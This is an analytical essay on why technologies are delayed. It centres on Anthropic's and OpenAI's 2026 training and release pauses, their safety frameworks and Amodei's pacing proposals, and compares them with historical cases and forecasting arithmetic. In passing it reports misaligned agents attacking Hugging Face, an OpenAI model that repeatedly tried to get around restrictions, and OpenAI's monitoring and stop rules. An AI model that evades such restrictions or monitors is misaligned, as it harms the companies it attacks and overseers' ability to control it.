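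### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as a delay to the model's release, but the paragraph of the announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) applies the six weeks to pretraining. Anthropic separately decided to pause releases until it gets better at detecting users who want to misuse its models, so that pause has no fixed length.

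Anthropic is spending the time on security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It has also built highly restricted computing clusters, where a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, would be harder to steal.

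Companies kept releasing new products that autumn, so what was on sale gave little sign of a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans.

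### The rules behind the decisions

OpenAI's decisions about Astra came partly from its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards even if a model has never done any harm. Once OpenAI had evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking, the policy required it to slow development until it had suitable protection, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

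A threshold determines when a developer must take more care, but not how much is enough. Judging that takes something like the safety case that Waymo prepared for its cars. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, but does not specify how much would always be sufficient. It is also changing its framework while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite began that August.

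Developers also have trouble collecting the evidence. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as that shown in the summer's incidents. It has since added tests for those behaviours, but says that the most worrying ones are still difficult to find before release. These checks have no end point as clear as a vaccine trial's, so the delay could be longer if developers keep finding reasons to check again, or shorter if they decide they have checked enough.

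Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy of pausing only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Later that year it paused some of its training anyway. Published commitments are therefore a poor guide to when a developer will or won't stop.

Short interruptions may become routine. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models while they practise tasks with software tools. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they receive an alert about a serious breach and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. If all of its computation were monitored this way, the company would get a sixth less useful work from the same chips. With effective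 computation growing 10.7-fold a year, it would need about four weeks to make up the loss.

### Calls for the whole industry to slow down

During the summer, senior staff and employees at several companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for coordination on the speed of AI development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the companies themselves as joining forces behind it. It also notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the companies had all settled on the milder word "pacing".

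In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the fullest case for slowing down. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The attack on Hugging Face had also persuaded him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

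He thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now, he argued, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that somebody can check whether it keeps its promises.
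2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon did the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed about pacing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

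The US government has allowed developers to delay their models but has not required them to. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would hold Astra back. President Trump has rejected the idea of slowing AI, and his accord with the developers is not legally binding. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised in September to make AI regulation a priority.

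Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks Congress for laws on risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators, recursive self-improvement and the pace of development. He would let regulators block internal training and use as well as sales. But he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first. Anthropic has given up six weeks so far, about a ninth of the shorter delay he had in mind in September.

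### Does withholding a model delay its effects?

Claude Mythos is the best case for testing whether withholding a model delays its use, because Anthropic kept it from the public for about four months. Gizmodo reports that in April the company said it would not release the model publicly because of the risk to cybersecurity. Anthropic's engineers were already using Mythos to search for weaknesses in the company's own systems, and their use of autonomous agents grew so much that the security team had to change how it controlled access.

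Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's internal systems in May 2026, up from less than 10% before early 2025. Its engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to a summary by Fudan University. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

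These are weak measures of productivity. A program can be long without being useful, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the research Claude had led. The figures also cover every version of Claude, so they don't isolate Mythos's contribution. Still, the sharpest reported rise in automated research began while the public could not use the company's best model. Withholding Mythos delayed its effects on customers by about four months but seems to have done little to slow research inside Anthropic.

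WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Anthropic has postponed only the pretraining of one model, but at that speed it could stop all work for six weeks and still make as much progress over twelve weeks as it would have at the old pace.

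Limits on internal use ought to matter more. OpenAI's September pause covered its staff's use of its best models as well as training, and Anthropic restricted one model internally while it improved its monitoring. Danger can also start with internal use. In July OpenAI described problems its staff had met with a model built for long tasks, which kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models had stopped.

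When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend the wait. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it gives people time to study each model before that model speeds up work on the next.

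A wait between models adds up in a way that a single pause does not. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer needs four months to produce each generation, and that work on the next cannot begin until the wait is over. Six generations would then take:

| Wait after each generation | Total time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | None |
| 14 days | About 27 months | About 3 months |
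| 60 days | About 36 months | About 12 months |
| 90 days | About 42 months | About 18 months |

The true delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. It could also shrink if a developer trained fewer, larger models. But the longer waits, unlike Anthropic's 14 days, could plausibly provide close to the year or two that Amodei asked for.

### Safety and business motives

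Companies might have other reasons to announce a delay. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose 15.9% eleven days later, on the day Amodei published his second essay. That rise is surprising if investors expected the delay to be costly. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the essay caused.

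The same post objects that no outsider saw the original start date for pretraining or will see when it actually starts. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Neither had direct evidence, but Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October. A company can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus, and even Tech Trenches accepts that something in the schedule changed.

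Anthropic also gave up products it could have sold. In spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back. These are the company's own accounts, but a firm interested only in publicity could have given up less.

Safety and commercial motives often lead to the same decision. If Anthropic protects its model weights, criminals cannot misuse them and competitors cannot copy its most valuable property. A developer whose agents attack other companies may lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has a commercial reason to stop for a few weeks. Critics have added to the pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices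 on the day of the stock market debut to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Longer delays would put safety in conflict with business interests, and competition limits how long a delay one company will accept. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Another of StanislavKrym's readers suggested that the delay did less competitive harm than it seemed to, because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems. If so, the delays in 2026 were tolerable partly because both companies were having trouble at once, although Google kept releasing models.

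Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, suspects that the leading developers want laws that keep competitors out. He argues that they can afford the lawyers that strict rules would require, so they would end up writing the rules. This is a fair worry about the legislation, but it doesn't explain the pauses well, because a company that stops its own training gives its competitors time to catch up.

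Outside evaluators may eventually provide better evidence than the companies' announcements. Anthropic has given access to staff from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says developers have not given evaluators the full access of an employee because they want to protect their trade secrets. He also thinks Amodei has not made an adequate case for his claim that AI can be built safely. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and for now it alone decides how much progress is enough.

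## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and how to count the delay

The eight cases in the table differ in how long the delay lasted and who could have ended it. Anthropic can end its delay whenever it is satisfied with its own progress. European farmers who want to grow newer kinds of GM maize have to wait for governments. The Maine shoe factory that still used line shafts in 1962 didn't have to wait for anyone.

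| Case | What came late | Main cause | Length | Did use continue elsewhere? | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors and computers in American firms | Higher productivity | Old equipment and slow reorganisation | About 40 years for motors, 26 for computers | Yes, new factories gained sooner | Cheaper power and computers, new ways of working |
| American nuclear power | New reactors | Weak demand and high interest rates, then regulation and opposition | At most 7 to 9 years per reactor from regulation and opposition | Yes, in France, South Korea and China | Policy has changed since 2024, but building is still slow |
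| GM maize in the EU | Planting | Governments' refusal and retailers' fear of losing customers | 28 years so far | Yes, in the Americas | Nothing yet |
| Robotaxis | Driverless rides for the public | Unready technology, then permits in some places | At most 17 months for permits in San Francisco, open-ended in New York | Yes, in Phoenix and Wuhan | Permits for individual companies |
| New drugs in the United States | Sales | The need to prove effectiveness | Several years per drug | Yes, in Britain | The rule remains, but governments sped up COVID-19 vaccines |
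| AI data centres | Construction | Local opposition and grid pauses | Months or years per site, probably weeks at most for AI training | Yes, in other towns | A new site or a new permit |
| AI products in Europe | Release | Privacy and competition law | 4 weeks to 18 months, partly for other reasons | Yes, in the United States | Changes that satisfied regulators |
| AI developers' own pauses | Training and release | Doubts about alignment and security | 11 days to about 4 months, with some still open | Yes, inside the developer | The developer's own judgement |

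These delays have different starting points, so their average would be meaningless. The 28-year delay for GM maize starts at a crop's approval, while the reactor figure compares the United States with France.

The AI delays are much shorter than the others, but chatbots have been in wide use for only four years, so no delay to them could have lasted longer than that. By 2002, European regulators had kept GM maize out for four years, and nobody could have known then that most of the delay was still to come.

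### Accidents and approval

Accidents explain less of the delay than Klee expected. Reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, GM crops caused no comparable disaster, and the two robotaxi accidents barely slowed Waymo.

Accidents have mattered most when a government responded with a rule for a whole industry, as the United States did after thalidomide. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after Fukushima and eventually closed every reactor. Biologists who stopped some genetic experiments in 1974 soon resumed them under guidelines they had helped to write. The length of a pause seems to depend a good deal on whether the people who control the restart want it, since the biologists wanted to resume and many German voters did not.

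When a product needs approval before sale, opponents only have to block approval, as they do under New York's driving law and local zoning rules. Yet the FDA authorised hundreds of AI devices in 2025 and finished its final review of Pfizer's vaccine in three weeks. How long approval delays a product therefore depends mainly on how much evidence the regulator demands.

### When lobbies can hold a technology back

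Governments gave up American-style reactors and GM maize more easily because coal and ordinary maize were close substitutes. Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tested this idea across many technologies. They began with a model in which firms choose between an old technology and a new one, and the sellers of the old one can pay legislators to regulate the new one. Firms adopt the new technology in spite of regulation if

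d × (c ÷ (c + t))^α ≥ 1

where d is how many times more output the new technology gives from the same quantity of equipment, c is the cost of a unit of either kind of equipment, and t is the extra cost that regulation adds to the new kind. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, describes how much output rises when a firm uses more equipment.

Suppose that α is 0.5 and that regulation doubles the cost of the new equipment. The left side is then about 0.71 × d, so firms will adopt a technology that is 50% more productive but not one that is 30% more productive. In the first case, the old sellers would waste their money by lobbying. In the second, they will lobby if their profits from keeping the market longer exceed what legislators want in return for their effort and the risk of losing office.

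Comin and Hobijn checked this against the spread of 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over about two centuries. They sorted the technologies by how far each had surpassed its predecessor. The Bessemer process made five tons of steel in half an hour, while the older crucible method took two weeks to make 50 pounds. Steamships, by contrast, were still only 20% faster than the best sailing ships in 1893. If lobbying delays adoption, institutions that make lobbying harder should speed up the spread of steamships more than the spread of Bessemer steel.

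The results matched the prediction. Democracy, civilian government and effective courts helped technologies with close predecessors more than they helped other technologies. Independent legislatures slowed those with close predecessors, presumably because lobbyists had fewer institutions to get past. Comin and Hobijn calculate that the effect amounts to half of the variation in how far technologies with close predecessors had spread. That may be too high, because they attribute to lobbying all of the extra effect these institutions had on such technologies. The result for courts disappeared in some of the stricter tests, and the results for democracy and civilian government shrank by about half when Comin and Hobijn considered only changes within each country over time.

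Boat owners opposed railways in China, as did officials who profited from carrying the rice tribute by canal. The obstacles included refused permits and blown-up bridges. China had 829 kilometres of track by 1899. Spain, which is about one-nineteenth the size, had reached that length 45 years earlier. Spain had no navigable rivers and so no canal owners to object, but it also differed from China in many other ways, so opposition from canal interests can't explain the whole 45-year gap.

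This research is limited as evidence about AI in two ways. The model assumes that the new technology always wins in the end, so it cannot be evidence that barriers are temporary. Only one of the 20 technologies, industrial robots, was mainly a way to save labour. Comin and Hobijn studied resistance from sellers protecting a product, but the strongest opposition to AI at work may come from employees trying to keep their jobs.

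If the model carries over, resistance should work best while AI is only somewhat better than the people it would replace, and weaken as the gap grows. Licensing is an exception, because it forbids a use outright instead of adding a cost that the gains from a good enough machine could outweigh.

Comin and Hobijn also expected old producers to have more influence when there were few of them, because small competing firms earn too little to pay for lobbying. New York's taxi drivers are a counterexample, since many of them compete for the same fares, but they had unions and a law that already favoured them.

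### Large sites and foreign rivals

Opponents of reactors and data centres have an obvious place to protest. This gives them power over a single project but much less over the technology, because a developer can move to another town. To slow AI training, a government would have to control nearly all the large sites at once.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments might do that. They would ban training above a set amount of computation, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research into better algorithms and into training spread over many locations, since either could let developers do without large sites. People could still use existing models, so the plan would delay the feasible training date while adoption of older models continued, which is the reverse of what professional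 licensing does.

None of the eight cases comes close to this. The Texas grid pause is the nearest, and it left out about 50 counties.

The usual objection is that rivals would overtake any country that held back. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives the example of England, which banned the export of certain machines and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology to itself. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, workers left, and the government repealed the bans as futile. The paper concludes that regulation could delay AI's economic impact but is unlikely to prevent a very large acceleration of growth.

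England tried to stop other countries from using its machines, which is harder than declining to use a technology at home. Europe has declined to grow most GM crops for decades despite American competition, partly because it can import the harvest. A country that restricted AI might similarly import AI services, unless it banned those too.

Military rivalry is harder to judge because none of the eight cases tests it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models it as a game between two countries. If only one government restrains its developers, it is exposed if the other country advances. If both do, both gain, because the risk of catastrophe falls and neither loses ground. An agreement to do this lasts only while each country could still catch up after discovering the other had cheated. In one scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level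 of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. The conclusion depends on assumed payoffs, and a government that cared more about winning than about avoiding catastrophe might behave differently.

Money creates pressure against strict rules even without a foreign rival. A reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* pointed out that a developer can train and sell an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, much sooner than the owner of a nuclear reactor. Politicians who wanted strict rules would therefore be giving up benefits that voters could already see. The reader thought that serious accidents might still win support for such rules.

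### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology and held back. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for the three that it has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments |
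| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards get blamed for harm to volunteers but not for delay |

The last estimate looks high, since challenge trials would probably have saved only a month or two.

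Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), it would cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Governments do not use it because scientists know too little about the risks, and they know too little because opponents have made it hard to fund research and run experiments. Golden Rice met a mild version of this problem when protesters destroyed a field trial. AI developers can do most of their experiments on their own computers, so opponents would find it much harder to keep them ignorant.

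*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from these cases, which Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger researched. Korzekwa thinks social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. He also thinks limiting use slows development, because builders get less practice and costs fall more slowly. He is mainly unsure whether anyone was really tempted. For example, cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone, but a utility can't charge for it. AI developers collect much of the value they create as revenue, so they have a stronger reason to keep going.

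*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, covers a wider range of cases. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the three dozen or so nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the mills. Maas has since collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says that many need much more work. Some may turn out not to be restraint. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the masculine image of petrol engines, but the electric cars also had poor batteries.

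Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution. AI earns money at every stage, and several companies are developing it.

All these lists have a selection problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, and then picks a promising one to investigate. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but not how often it happens. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 technologies suffer long delays, and that historians write about 60% of those but only 2% of the rest. They would describe 30 technologies with long delays and 19 without. A reader would conclude that most technologies suffer long delays, when only one in 20 does.

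Maas points to a bias in the other direction. Technologies that nobody built leave few records, and people later assume they would never have worked. Comin and Hobijn avoid the first problem by starting from a list of major technologies, but their list leaves out any that opponents stopped for good. A forecaster would need a list of technologies drawn up when they were new, including those that alarmed people and then spread on time, but nobody has yet assembled one.

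Without such a list, forecasters tend to treat delay as all or nothing. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Her own examples differ in length and cause. The FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. After Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect, 11 years passed before anyone made a serious effort to turn it into a drug, although nobody was trying to prevent it.

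### Delays that overlap

A forecaster who has estimated several delays might be tempted to add them together. That is correct only if each obstacle has to wait for the one before. If people can work on them at the same time, wide use begins when the last obstacle falls:

date of wide use = the latest of (start of each obstacle + its length)

In an invented example, a developer finishes a transformative model in 2032, and regulators take five years to approve it for use in hospitals. Hospitals also need ten years to reorganise, but they began in 2024 with weaker models, so they are ready in 2034. Regulators approve the model in 2037. The delay is five years, whereas adding the two periods would give 15. Abolishing the approval process would bring wide use forward by only three years, because hospitals would not be ready before 2034.

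The shorter of two overlapping delays still matters when their lengths are uncertain. If two independent obstacles start together and each is equally likely to take two years or six, each takes four years on average. The chance that at least one takes six years is 75%, so the average wait for both is five years.

The overlapping trials and manufacturing of COVID-19 vaccines best support the assumption that delays overlap. The obstacles to diagnostic AI can also operate all at once, so the delay from each is masked by the others. But opponents of Golden Rice could challenge its permit only after regulators had issued it, and American reactor builders often had to stop work while engineers responded to a new rule. Delays caused by opponents seem more likely to come one after another, because opponents can wait until one obstacle is cleared before raising the next.

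Earlier models have given firms a head start on reorganising, but it is easy to exaggerate. About a quarter of American businesses were using AI by October 2026, but a firm that has used a chatbot to write letters for four years has completed much less than four years of a ten-year reorganisation.

Published estimates can overlap too. Barnett's estimate of three to ten years covers regulation alone, while Alexander's median of ten years for diffusion allows for regulation. Adding the two would count some of the same years twice.

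### A chance of delay

Most people who expect a delay aren't certain of it. Suppose a technical forecast gives some event a 5% chance of happening in each year from 2028 to 2048, and regulation has a 30% chance of delaying it by ten years. Then 3.5 of each year's 5 percentage points stay where they are and 1.5 move ten years later. The yearly chance becomes 3.5% from 2028 to 2038, 5% from 2038 to 2048, when the delayed and undelayed cases overlap, and 1.5% from 2048 to 2058.

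| | Technical forecast | With the chance of delay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2030.0 | 2030.9 | 0.9 years |
| Median | 2038.0 | 2041.0 | 3 years |
| 90th percentile | 2046.0 | 2051.3 | 5.3 years |

The average delay is 30% of ten years, or three years. Adding three years to the whole forecast would give the right median but put the 10th percentile about two years too late. A possible delay is therefore little reason for someone who worries about early arrival to change their plans.

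That last conclusion depends on the delay being equally likely whenever the technology arrives. If Leicht is right about backlash, delay is more likely when progress is fast. If the chance of delay were 60% when the technology arrives before 2038 and zero when it arrives later, the average delay would still be three years. But the 10th percentile would move by three years, the median by almost four and the 90th percentile by less than one. The evidence from data centres does not yet suggest effects this large.

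Some forecasts instead estimate the chance of arrival by a deadline. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes a decision by society to slow or halt development among the things that could prevent AGI by that year. A forecaster who takes this approach has to distinguish the chance of regulation from the chance that regulation delays arrival past the deadline. In the example, the technical chance of arrival by 2043 is 75%. Multiplying it by the 70% chance of no regulation gives 52.5%, but this assumes that any regulation would push arrival past 2043. Even with a ten-year delay, the event would happen by 2043 if its technical date fell before 2033, so the correct figure is 60%.

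The cases support some of the numbers in this example better than others. The range from 2028 to 2048 comes from the spread of technical forecasts, and the cases have no bearing on it. A ten-year delay is plausible for one industry in one region, since Europe has kept out most GM crops for much longer. It is much less plausible for the whole world, because in all eight cases use continued somewhere. The 30% is a guess. Nuclear power and GM crops make up two of the eight cases, or 25%, but they were included because they are well known as long delays.

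### Holding back use while research continues

A delay to public use widens the gap between internal and public models if developers keep improving theirs. Suppose, for illustration, that a government bars the public from new models for two years, while capability inside the developers doubles every four months. Two years contain six doublings, so by the end the best internal model would be 2⁶, or 64, times ahead of the public one on the chosen measure of capability, though not necessarily 64 times as useful. If the measure is the length of task that a model can complete, and the public model can manage an hour's work, the internal one could manage 64 hours' work, or about a week and a half of a person's working time.

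The gap depends heavily on how fast capability improves. It would be 16-fold if capability doubled every six months, and 8-fold if it doubled every eight months. Lost sales could slow improvement by leaving developers less money for chips. Korzekwa's point about practice also applies, since developers learn from the mistakes that customers find.

Claude Mythos is the closest real example, but Anthropic withheld it from the public for only about four months. That is one doubling at the assumed rate, so the case supports the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to what would happen over two years. The assumption can also fail altogether, as it did in September, when OpenAI paused internal use of its best models as well as training.

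When the two years ended, customers would receive all six doublings at once. They would have had no practice with the models in between, so they would only then begin some of the reorganisation they might otherwise have done during the ban.
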